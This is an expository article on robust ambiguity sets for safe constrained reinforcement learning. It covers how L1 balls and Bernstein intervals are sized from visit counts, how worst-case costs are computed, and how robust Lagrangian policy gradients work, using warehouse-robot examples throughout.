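# Robust ambiguity sets for rarely visited states in safe reinforcement learning

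## The problem of keeping to a cost limit in states the agent has hardly seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a delivery robot should be quick but seldom hit anything. To keep to such a limit, the agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, and while it is still learning it can do this reliably only in situations it has been in many times. In other situations it has few observations or none. Robust ambiguity sets are one way to deal with this lack of data. The agent keeps a set of models that fit its data, with a wider range of models where the data are sparse, and accepts a way of acting only if the limit holds under the worst model in the set.

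### Rewards, costs and a budget

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the robot's position and surroundings), actions (drive on, turn, stop) and a transition model $p$, where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

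Every step $t$ of a run brings a reward $r$ and, in the constrained version of the model, a cost $c$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, so that the near future counts for more than the distant one. The same weighting serves for costs. A policy then has an expected reward and an expected cost under a given transition model:

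$$R(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100.

A constrained MDP asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget $B$:

$$\max_\pi R(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,p)\le B.$$

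*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a limit $B$ on average cost among the most popular ways to express a safety requirement. It is popular partly because cost and reward have the same mathematical form, so one can combine them with a weight on the cost and reuse ordinary methods. The best policy under such a limit sometimes has to randomise between a high-reward action and a safer one so that the average cost equals $B$.

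### How an estimated model misleads

Solving the constrained MDP requires the transition model, which the agent does not know and must estimate from counts. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ and observed the next state, and let $n(s,a,s')$ be the number of those times in which the next state was $s'$. The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$. This is called the nominal model, and the direct approach is to solve the constrained MDP as if it were correct.

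For example, a robot chooses once per run between a road, with reward 5, and a shortcut, with reward 8. A collision has cost 1, and the budget is 0.05, so on average at most one run in twenty may end in a collision. The robot has taken the road 1,000 times and collided 30 times; it has taken the shortcut three times without a collision. The nominal model therefore puts the collision probabilities at 0.03 and 0. Both actions fit the budget and the shortcut has the higher reward, so the best policy under this model always takes the shortcut. If the true collision probability on the shortcut is 0.2, the policy's expected cost is four times the budget. Yet three trips without a collision would still happen with probability $0.8^3$, or about one half. Over 1,000 trips, a collision rate of 0.2 would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

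Optimisation makes this problem worse than chance alone would, because the agent picks dangerous actions that happen to look harmless and avoids harmless ones that happen to look dangerous. The errors that end up in the policy therefore mostly understate the danger, and errors are largest where visit counts are low. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) starts from the same observation, noting in its abstract that real performance often differs significantly from what the designer expected of the estimated model.

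Over long runs, even an estimate that is right on average can make a policy look safer than it is. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example with two equally probable models, in which a policy is unsafe although it looks safe in the average of the two. Suppose a state is equally likely to be one the robot can always leave after one step or a trap it can never leave, and every step there costs 1. In the averaged model, the robot gets out with probability one half at each step, so its expected discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 2. The actual cost is either 1 or 100, an average of 50.5. The agent could find out which by visiting the state once, but until then it has only the averaged model to plan with.

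### Asking for the worst case

The robust answer replaces the single estimate by an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, the set of all transition models that the agent still treats as possible. The common choice is an L1 ball for each state and action: all distributions over next states whose summed absolute difference from the nominal one is at most some radius, which shrinks as the visit count grows. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, put such sets into the constrained problem. Written for rewards, it becomes

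$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} C(\pi,p)\le B.$$

The left side of the constraint is the policy's worst-case cost. *Fuz-RL* (2026) still starts from a nominal model, a radius and a safety budget.

For the robot, the set of possible models comes down to a range of collision probabilities for each action. Standard 95 per cent upper limits are about 0.04 for the road, which had 30 collisions in 1,000 trips, and 0.63 for the shortcut, which had none in three. The road therefore meets the cost limit of 0.05, while the shortcut far exceeds it. If the robot mixes the two, it can take the shortcut in fewer than two runs out of a hundred before the worst-case cost reaches the limit. The shortcut is ruled out, despite an estimated collision probability of zero, because that estimate rests on only three trips.

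Robust MDPs come from operations research. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), and Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), worked out how to solve them, and Grand-Clément traces the idea back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The methods in these papers protect a single objective. In 2012, it still seemed impossible to Moldovan and Abbeel to use Nilim and El Ghaoui's method to constrain safety while optimising a separate exploration objective.

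The guarantee from the worst-case constraint depends on coverage, the event that the true transition model lies in the ambiguity set. If the true model is in the set, the policy's true expected cost cannot exceed the highest expected cost over the set, which is at most $B$. So if coverage has probability at least $1-\delta$, the true expected cost is at most $B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Grand-Clément sets the corresponding statement for rewards as an exercise.

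This $\delta$ describes how often a sample of this size would produce a set that misses the true model, which is different from the chance of an accident. The two limits in the example each fail for at most 5 in 100 samples, so both hold with probability at least 0.9. The collision probability of 0.03 or 0.04 on the road describes what happens within a run for a given model. Accidents average out over many runs, but if the set misses the true model, the robot may exceed its budget on every trip until it collects new data and revises the set.

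### Safe when, and in which runs?

"The agent satisfies the constraint" can mean at least three things, and guarantees for one of them often get read as guarantees for another.

The weakest reading of a cost limit requires only the final policy to keep to it, so the agent may exceed the budget while it learns. Wachi and colleagues mark for each algorithm in their survey whether its safety guarantee covers training or only the time after convergence. For expected cumulative costs, most guarantees for agents that learn by interacting cover only the time after convergence, though doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration (DOPE) has guarantees for both periods. Some of the best-known algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation, have no theoretical safety guarantee in the survey's table.

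How long it takes to reach a safe final policy depends on how much room the budget leaves. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that its algorithm returns a policy with no constraint violation, and with expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best, after a number of runs of order

$$\frac{S\,A\,H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of a run, and $\zeta$ measures the slack in the constraint. Halve the slack and the bound quadruples. That may be acceptable in a simulator. On a physical robot those runs are themselves the danger.

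Safe learning is the stricter requirement that every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. For rarely visited states, this requirement matters most, because the agent meets them while learning. It also needs a stronger statistical guarantee, because the agent recomputes its ambiguity set as data come in, and the true model has to lie in every set that the agent uses to approve a policy.

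Even then, a policy whose expected cost is within the budget can far exceed it in individual runs. Some applications need every run to be safe, and Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, require the total damage in a run to stay within a fixed limit with probability one. Their example has one state and two actions. Going left brings reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If the limit is four units, a policy that goes left with probability 0.8 at every step incurs exactly four on average, but about a third of its runs incur five or more, and a tenth incur at least ten. The best policy under the stricter requirement goes left four times and then right. It has to remember the damage so far, which a policy that looks only at the current state cannot do.

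A limit on the probability that a run goes wrong falls between a limit on average cost and a requirement that holds with certainty. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 ensures that a run has at most a 5% chance of meeting an unsafe state. The converse fails, because one bad run can contain many unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable cost function makes the expected-cost constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter requirements usually reduce reward. Requirements can also be combined, as in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which treats problems in which the constraint must hold almost surely even during training. The worst-case cost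 constraints defined above limit the average cost over runs. Whether they secure a safe final policy or safety during training depends on when the agent applies them.

### Optimism, pessimism and the exploration dilemma

A set of plausible models has an older use in reinforcement learning, and it points the other way. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, describes both. To value an action, an agent averages the values $v(s')$ of the states that may follow. The optimistic algorithm UCRL2 does so under the most favourable model in its confidence set, and a robust MDP under the least favourable:

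$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s').$$

R-Max, another optimistic method, assigns the highest possible reward to states and actions that are still unknown. This sends the agent where it has the least data.

A good reason for optimism is that an agent that acts on an optimistic mistake gathers the data to correct it. An optimistic robot assumes that the shortcut is free of collisions, takes it, and finds out whether it is. If it collides four times in twenty trips, even a 95 per cent lower limit on the collision probability lies above 0.05. The robot then stops taking the shortcut, but only after four collisions.

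A pessimistic robot avoids those collisions, but it is slow to correct its estimate when it is wrong. Suppose the shortcut is safe. The robot needs 59 clean trips before its upper limit falls below 0.05, and it has made three. To stay within its budget, it can take the shortcut in only about one run out of sixty at first, and more often as clean trips accumulate. The remaining 56 trips therefore take roughly 600 runs, in most of which the robot earns 5 instead of 8. The wait is even longer if the limit has to hold at every check along the way, because such a limit must be wider.

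Optimistic exploration methods that simply favour rarely visited states also typically assume ergodicity, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, so no mistake is final. Safety problems tend to violate this assumption. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to its starting point. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

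An agent can be pessimistic about the constraint and optimistic in choosing what to explore within it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does this with a method called SOOPER, which penalises uncertainty when it plans for safety and adds an exploration bonus when it looks for reward. In its experiments, more pessimism made constraint satisfaction more robust but lowered performance. SOOPER starts from a policy trained beforehand. Without one, an agent that has not yet made a trip must allow for any collision probability between 0 and 1 on both the road and the shortcut. Every policy then has a worst-case cost of 1 against a budget of 0.05, so no policy is admissible.

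The exploration dilemma is that the agent can learn about a rarely visited state only by visiting it, but the worst-case constraint keeps it away until it has learned about it. More computation cannot supply the missing information. Moldovan and Abbeel call it critical for safety that an agent can learn about state-action pairs before visiting them. This requires a model in which outcomes at one state-action pair are evidence about others. Separate L1 balls provide no such evidence because each is built only from visits to its own state-action pair.

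## How the L1 ball is built and how its worst case is computed

To apply a worst-case constraint, an agent needs a radius for each L1 ball and a way to find the worst model among the infinitely many that the balls allow. The radius comes from a statistical bound and depends mainly on the visit count. An assumption makes the search for the worst model easy, but it also makes the answer pessimistic.

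### From visit counts to a radius

Suppose the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ $n$ times. The L1 error of its estimate is

$$\|\hat p-p\|_1=\sum_{s'}\big|\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

It lies between 0 and 2, and it equals 2 when the two distributions have no next state in common. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that, with $S$ possible next states and any true distribution,

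$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\varepsilon\big)\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao, Weissman and colleagues, 2018) restates this bound and tightens it for small samples.

The factor $2^S$ comes from counting groups of states. The L1 error is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequency of any group of next states exceeds the group's true probability. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability of an excess of $\varepsilon/2$ or more to $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^S$ groups, but the empty group and the group of all states always have zero error. The probability that at least one of the other groups has an excess this large is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (a union bound),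 so the L1 error is $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $(2^S - 2)e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$.

Coverage requires all the balls to be right at once. With $A$ actions there are $SA$ pairs, so a second union bound gives each pair a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$. Setting the right-hand side above equal to $\delta/(SA)$, solving for $\varepsilon$ and dropping the negligible $-2$ yields the radius

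$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) gives this as the standard choice. Requiring more confidence increases the radius only slightly, because $\delta$ appears only inside the logarithm. The radius grows much faster with the number of states $S$, because $\ln 2^S$ is about $0.69\,S$.

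### What the radius costs in visits

Take a delivery robot in a warehouse with 100 floor cells as its states. It has five actions (four directions and waiting), and $\delta$ is 0.05. Then $SA/\delta$ is 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.2, while $\ln 2^{100}$ is 69.3. Twice their sum is 157, so

$$\psi\approx\sqrt{157/n}.$$

After 39 visits to a state-action pair, the radius is still above 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions. The ball therefore still contains every distribution over the 100 cells, as it did before the first visit. The radius falls to 1 after 157 visits and to 0.1 after about 15,700. With 500 pairs, reaching a radius of 0.1 everywhere takes nearly eight million steps, even if the robot divides them evenly among the pairs.

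Part of this is because the bound is loose. The improvement by Mardia and colleagues applies when the number of states is at least about 0.8 times the number of visits. With their constants, the ball starts to exclude some distributions after 11 visits instead of 40, and its radius is about 1.4 after 39 visits. Their improvement no longer applies at 15,700 visits.

The radius does, however, need to grow with the number of states $S$. Agrawal and Jia stated a bound in 2017 that did not depend on $S$, but *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterargument for large samples. If the true distribution is uniform, the typical L1 error grows with $\sqrt S$, and the error is seldom far from its typical size. For 100 states, this result implies a typical error of about $7.9/\sqrt n$. The radius above is $12.5/\sqrt n$, only about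 60 per cent larger. The bound without $S$ would give a radius of $4.3/\sqrt n$, and the ball would almost always exclude the true distribution.

An agent can shrink the ball greatly if it knows the support, which is the set of possible next states. A robot that moves one cell at a time can only stay where it is or reach one of the four neighbouring cells. With five possible next states, $2^{100}$ becomes $2^5$ and the formula becomes $\psi\approx\sqrt{25.4/n}$. The ball then starts to exclude distributions after 7 visits, and its radius reaches 0.1 after about 2,500 visits.

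Knowledge of which next states are possible has to come from a map or from physics. If an agent ruled out every next state it had not yet seen, it would leave rare accidents out of its ambiguity set, and coverage would fail where it matters. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer assume nothing about the support and bound the error by a quantity computed from the observed frequencies. This quantity is small when a few next states account for nearly all the observations, so the radius can shrink without a map. The ball still includes distributions that give some probability to next states the agent has never seen.

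### Counts that depend on the agent's own choices

Weissman's bound applies to a number of visits fixed before the data are collected. A learning agent does not fix this number in advance, because it chooses where to go based on what it has seen. Suppose it recomputes the ball after every visit and adopts an action as soon as the worst-case cost falls within the budget. It may then adopt the action because of a lucky run of data. The radius allows a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per pair at any single count, but the agent may check at thousands of counts, so the true distribution is more likely to fall outside the ball at one of them. If the agent kept checking forever with a radius of the form constant$/\sqrt n$, this would happen at some point with probability 1, unless the outcome of the action is deterministic.

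Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, use a version of Weissman's bound that holds at all counts simultaneously. Divided over the $SA$ pairs, it gives

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\ln\frac{\sqrt{n+1}\,(2^S-2)\,SA}{\delta}}.$$

The extra factor $\sqrt{n+1}$ is inside the logarithm, so it has little effect. With 100 possible next states, the ball becomes informative after 42 visits instead of 40, and a radius of 0.1 takes about 16,700 visits instead of 15,700. The relative increase is larger when the support is small and known, where that radius takes about 3,300 visits instead of 2,500. The L1 figures below use the simpler radius for a fixed count.

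### The worst distribution in one ball

Let $J(s')$ be the cost-to-go of a next state, meaning the expected cost that the agent will still incur from there. For one pair, the worst case is the distribution in the ball with the highest expected cost-to-go:

$$\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')J(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|p-\hat p\|_1\le\psi.$$

This is a linear programme, but the agent needs no general solver for it. Shifting an amount $m$ of probability from one next state to another changes the L1 distance by $2m$, so the ball allows a total shift of $\psi/2$. Each unit shifted raises the expected cost by the difference in cost-to-go between where it arrives and where it came from. The best destination is always the most expensive next state, and the best source is always the cheapest one that still has probability left. The computation therefore runs as follows:

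1. Sort the next states by cost-to-go.
2. Add $\psi/2$ to the nominal probability of the most expensive one, stopping at 1.
3. Take the same amount away from the cheapest one. If its probability reaches zero first, continue with the next cheapest.

Suppose the robot's next cell is open floor with nominal probability 0.7, a busy crossing with 0.2 or a loading ramp with 0.1, and the costs-to-go are 1, 4 and 10. The nominal expected cost-to-go is 2.5. With $\psi=0.4$, the worst case shifts 0.2 of the probability from the open floor to the ramp, so the probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The expected cost-to-go rises by $0.2 \times (10-1) = 1.8$, to 4.3. Russel and colleagues show that, in general, the worst case differs from the nominal value by at most $\psi/2$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values.

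*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) solves the worst-case problem for all radii at once. The method starts with the nominal distribution at radius zero and tracks the solution as the radius grows, changing only two probabilities at a time. Having the solution for every radius is useful when the actions in a state share one total radius, because the algorithm must then find the worst-case division of that total among them.

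### From one step to a whole run

The costs-to-go in this calculation are themselves worst-case quantities, since the model may be wrong at later steps too. For a policy $\pi$ they satisfy the robust Bellman equation

$$J(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')J(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the ball for the pair $(s,a)$. An ordinary Bellman equation has the nominal distribution in place of the maximum.

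To solve it, the agent starts with $J=0$ everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats. In each sweep it sorts the states once, because the order is the same for all pairs, and then runs the greedy shift for each pair. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 sweeps cut the error to a hundredth of its initial value. For runs of fixed length without discounting, the agent works backwards from the last step and needs one sweep per step. The value of $J$ at the starting state is the policy's worst-case cost, which the agent compares with the budget $B$.

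With a single objective, the same recursion also finds the best policy. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) write it for rewards in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, with an outer maximum over actions and an inner minimum over models. The recursion alone is not enough when a cost budget is added to the reward objective, because the model that is worst for cost is generally not the worst for reward.

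### Why the recursion needs a rectangular set

The recursion finds the worst distribution at one pair while holding the worst costs-to-go at all other states fixed. The result is the true worst case only if some single model in the set contains all of these worst distributions. Rectangular sets ensure this because any choice from one pair's ball can be combined with any choice from another's. For general sets, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, as both Russel and colleagues and Behzadian and colleagues point out, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

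The drawback of a rectangular set is that it contains combinations that could not occur. Suppose there is a pallet in one of two aisles and the robot has no data on which one. A route through both aisles hits the pallet exactly once. The rectangular set treats the aisles separately, so it also contains a model with a pallet in each, and the worst case for the route is two collisions. With a limit of one collision, the robot would reject the route, even though the route meets that limit whichever aisle the pallet is in.

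Rectangular sets are pessimistic even when the estimation errors for different pairs are independent. If a route uses 20 pairs and the agent has estimated each from separate data, some estimates will be too high and others too low. The total of 20 independent errors of similar size is typically about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, times a single error. In the worst case, all 20 errors are in the dangerous direction, so the total is about 20 times a single error.

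None of this threatens the guarantee, which requires only that the ambiguity set contain the true model. Behzadian and colleagues prove this for rectangular and other sets. The agent does lose reward, however, because it rejects some safe policies.

### A staircase the robot has never fallen down

The pessimism is greatest for rare disasters. Suppose one cell of the warehouse is a staircase. Falling down it has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost. The robot has never fallen. It also does not know the support of its transition distributions, so each ball allows all 100 cells as next states.

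The staircase has the highest cost-to-go, so the greedy solution shifts $\psi/2$ to it at every step. It does so even at the far end of the building, because nothing in the set prevents the robot from jumping across the floor. With $\psi=0.1$, the worst-case probability of a fall is 0.05 per step. Over a run of 20 steps it comes to

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The robot has by then visited every pair on its route 15,700 times, over 300,000 steps in all, without a single fall.

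To bring the worst case down to 5 per cent per run, the probability per step must fall to 0.00256 and the radius to 0.0051. That takes $157/0.0051^2$, or about 6 million, visits to every pair on the route. If each run visits each of these pairs once and a step lasts a second, the robot needs nearly four years to collect them.

When the support is known, only cells that border the staircase can lead to it in one step, which rules out a direct fall from most of the building. Suppose the route always keeps one cell between the robot and a long staircase, and the policy steers back whenever the robot strays. The robot then falls only if it makes two errors in a row, one into the cell between and one onto the stairs. With a radius of 0.1, which now takes about 2,500 visits, the worst-case probability of a fall in 20 steps is about 4 per cent.

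That figure assumes that the robot has also made 2,500 visits to the cells in between. A policy that keeps to its route hardly ever enters them. If the robot has no data there, the balls for those cells contain every distribution over their five possible next states, including one in which the robot always falls. A single error is then enough to cause a fall, and the worst case goes back above 60 per cent. So the route can be unacceptable because of cells beside it that the robot has rarely or never visited, however well it knows the route.

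### Intervals for single transitions

An L1 ball makes poor use of evidence about rare events because its radius shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of which outcomes the agent observes. For example, 15,700 visits without a fall are much stronger evidence against a fall probability of 0.05 than the same number of visits would be for distinguishing an outcome probability of 0.50 from 0.55. An agent can use this stronger evidence by putting a separate interval around each transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

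The simplest such interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With failure probability $\delta$ divided over all $S^2A$ transitions, its half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}},$$

about $2.7/\sqrt n$ in the warehouse. The L1 ball can shift $6.3/\sqrt n$ to the staircase, so the interval is already an improvement. It still shrinks only with $1/\sqrt n$.

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account, and the variance of a rare event is small. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2019), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, use intervals with half-width

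$$2\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}\,L}+\frac{6L}{n},\qquad L=\ln\frac{6SAn}{\delta}.$$

If the agent has never seen the transition, $\hat p$ is zero and the first term vanishes, leaving a term that falls almost as fast as $1/n$. Bourel and colleagues use a related interval whose variance term contains the unknown probability, so the agent has to solve for the end points numerically. Both kinds of interval hold at all counts simultaneously.

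The table below compares the sets for the robot that has never fallen, assuming the staircase is a possible next state at each of the 20 steps.

| Set | Worst-case chance of a fall after 15,700 visits per pair | Visits per pair needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball, 100 possible next states | 64% | 6 million |
| L1 ball, five known next states | 33% | 970,000 |
| Hoeffding intervals | 35% | 1.1 million |
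| Bernstein intervals of Fruit and colleagues | 15% | 51,000 |
| Bernstein intervals of Bourel and colleagues | 8% | 27,000 |

Exact binomial intervals, the Clopper-Pearson kind that some shields use, would need only about 5,400 visits at a fixed count.

Bernstein intervals, however, are loose when a state has few visits. With the constants of Fruit and colleagues, the upper limit for an unseen transition stays at 1 until the 94th visit, and the interval allows less probability on the staircase than the L1 ball does only after about 250 visits. The L1 ball is therefore the better choice for states that the agent has visited a few dozen times.

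Intervals can also be worse when many next states are dangerous, because they limit each probability separately while the L1 ball limits the total shift. Suppose the robot has ended up equally often in five safe cells and the other 95 are dangerous. After 15,700 visits, the L1 ball lets 0.05 of the probability move to the dangerous cells. The intervals of Fruit and colleagues let about 0.18 move, since each of the five safe cells can give up almost 0.04. An agent can also require a model to lie in both sets, provided it splits $\delta$ between them.

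The worst case over intervals is no harder to compute. The agent sets the probability of every next state to its lower limit, then raises the probabilities to their upper limits, starting with the highest-cost state, until they add up to 1. Bourel and colleagues use this procedure optimistically, starting with the highest-value state.

Bernstein intervals also benefit from a small support, even when the support is unknown. Fruit and colleagues show this by bounding an optimistic learner's regret, the reward it loses over time compared with the best policy. For long runs, their bound grows with $\sqrt{\Gamma S}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states that any state-action pair can lead to. The bound for the original UCRL2, which uses L1 balls, has a factor of $S$ instead. In the warehouse, these factors are 22 for the Bernstein intervals and 100 for UCRL2.

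### Sets shaped by the costs

An error in the model matters only as far as it changes the expected cost. If two next states have the same cost-to-go, moving probability between them does not change the expected cost, yet the L1 ball limits that error as strictly as any other. Behzadian and colleagues make this precise with the span of a set, the difference between the highest and lowest expected values that its distributions give. They show that the robust policy's guarantee falls short of the best guarantee any policy could have at the same confidence by at most the largest span of any state-action pair's set, divided by $1-\gamma$. The bound does not include the volume of the set. At $\gamma=0.99$, each unit of the largest span can lower the guaranteed return by up to 100 units.

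Weighted norms reduce the span. A weighted L1 ball contains the distributions with

$$\sum_{s'}w_{s'}\,\big|p(s')-\hat p(s')\big|\le\psi,$$

so probability is harder to shift to or from a next state with a large weight. Russel and colleagues make each weight proportional to the distance between the state's estimated value and a central value. The set becomes narrow where errors are costly and wide where they are harmless. They derive a new coverage bound for the weighted ball, and another for weighted L$_\infty$ sets, which limit the largest single error instead of the sum.

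They tested these sets on RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims against a current towards a large reward, using 100 samples for each state and action. At 95 per cent confidence, the ordinary L1 ball, the ordinary L$_\infty$ set and an L1 set based on Bernstein's inequality each guaranteed a return of 490. The three results matched to the second decimal, which suggests that all three sets were too wide to guarantee more than the agent could get anyway. Weights raised the guarantee to 655 for the L1 ball and to 7,156 for the L$_\infty$ set. Bayesian credible regions, which start from a prior distribution over models, gave even higher guarantees.

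The gain for the L$_\infty$ set is large, but the coverage bounds hold for weights that do not depend on the sample. Good weights depend on the value function, which the agent has to estimate from data. If the agent uses the same data to choose the weights and to build the set, proving coverage requires a further argument.

One proof in Russo (2019), *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, uses a set that limits only the error in the expected value under the true optimal value function. This error is a single number per pair, so the factor $2^S$ disappears. In the warehouse, a set of this kind for a known cost-to-go between 0 and 1 would need about 8.5 times fewer visits than the L1 ball. Russo notes that the agent cannot use his set because it does not know the optimal value function. With a cost constraint, every policy also has its own cost-to-go. The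 L1 ball needs more data because it limits the error for every possible cost-to-go at once, which also lets an agent search through many policies with one set of balls and keep the same coverage.

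## Optimising a policy under a worst-case cost constraint

An agent can use its L1 balls to compute the worst-case cost of any policy, but it still has to find a high-reward policy whose worst-case cost stays within the budget. In an ordinary constrained MDP, it can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the policy meets the budget. This is harder with a set of models, because the model that is worst for reward often differs from the one that is worst for cost.

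### The robust constrained policy gradient

In their 2020 paper on robust constrained MDPs, Russel and colleagues use such a price. Let $\underline R(\pi)$ be the lowest expected reward of policy $\pi$ under any model in the set, and $\overline C(\pi)$ its worst-case cost. The price is a number $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and the agent tries to solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big[\underline R(\pi)-\lambda\big(\overline C(\pi)-B\big)\Big].$$

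The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. After a simulated run with discounted reward $g$ and discounted cost $h$, the agent takes two small steps:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\,(g-\lambda h)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(h-B).$$

The first step favours the actions of runs that brought much reward net of the priced cost. The second raises the price after a run over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, after a run under budget. The price changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt. By standard arguments, according to Russel and colleagues, the two converge to a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy raises the Lagrangian and no small change to the price lowers it. (Their paper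 minimises costs, but its printed algorithm picks the least costly model and moves towards higher cost. The steps above have the signs that the derivation requires.)

The simulated runs follow the worst-case model, which the agent finds with the greedy shift of probability. But the Lagrangian contains two worst cases, one for reward and one for cost, and a run can follow only one model. Russel and colleagues argue that reward and cost come from the same run in reality, so the user should choose the model for whichever matters more.

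Wang and colleagues raised another objection in 2022, as reported in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The worst model changes with the policy, but the method treats it as fixed, so its steps may not follow the true gradient. By Danskin's theorem, treating it as fixed does no harm when a single model is worst and the agent computes it exactly. But the method estimates the worst model from sampled runs and then uses it for both worst cases.

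Russel and colleagues tested the method on one task, in which a seller orders stock to meet random demand. They computed the radius from visit counts, but drew 100 samples for every state-action pair, so the counts were all equal. The non-robust policy had a slightly higher expected return than the robust ones. The constrained robust policy did better than the unconstrained one, which is odd, since a constraint cannot raise the best worst-case return. They plotted only returns, so the test does not show whether the constrained policy kept to its budget.

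### Worst for reward, for cost or for both together

Suppose the warehouse robot's next cell is open floor with nominal probability 0.8, a blocked aisle with 0.1 or a busy crossing with 0.1. The expected further rewards from these cells are 10, 0 and 8, respectively, and the expected further costs are 0, 0 and 0.5. A radius of 0.2 allows 0.1 of the probability to shift between these cells.

| Model | Expected reward | Expected cost |
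|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| Worst for reward (0.1 moves from floor to aisle) | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| Worst for cost (0.1 moves from floor to crossing) | 8.6 | 0.10 |

Suppose the cost budget is 0.06. A robot that trains on the model with the lowest reward measures a cost of 0.05 and lets the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint fall to zero, although its worst-case cost is 0.10. If it trains on the model with the highest cost instead, it detects the violation but overestimates its worst-case reward. Overestimating reward is the better error when the constraint is a safety limit, and the E4 algorithm uses the highest-cost model to compute its escape policies.

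*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) uses the model that minimises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. This accounts for both reward and cost, but which model is worst depends on $\lambda$. In the example, the worst next cell is the blocked aisle when $\lambda$ is below 16 and the crossing when it is above 16. A robot that starts with $\lambda = 1$ therefore measures a cost of 0.05, lowers $\lambda$ and misses the violation. If it starts with $\lambda = 50$, it measures a cost of 0.10 and raises $\lambda$.

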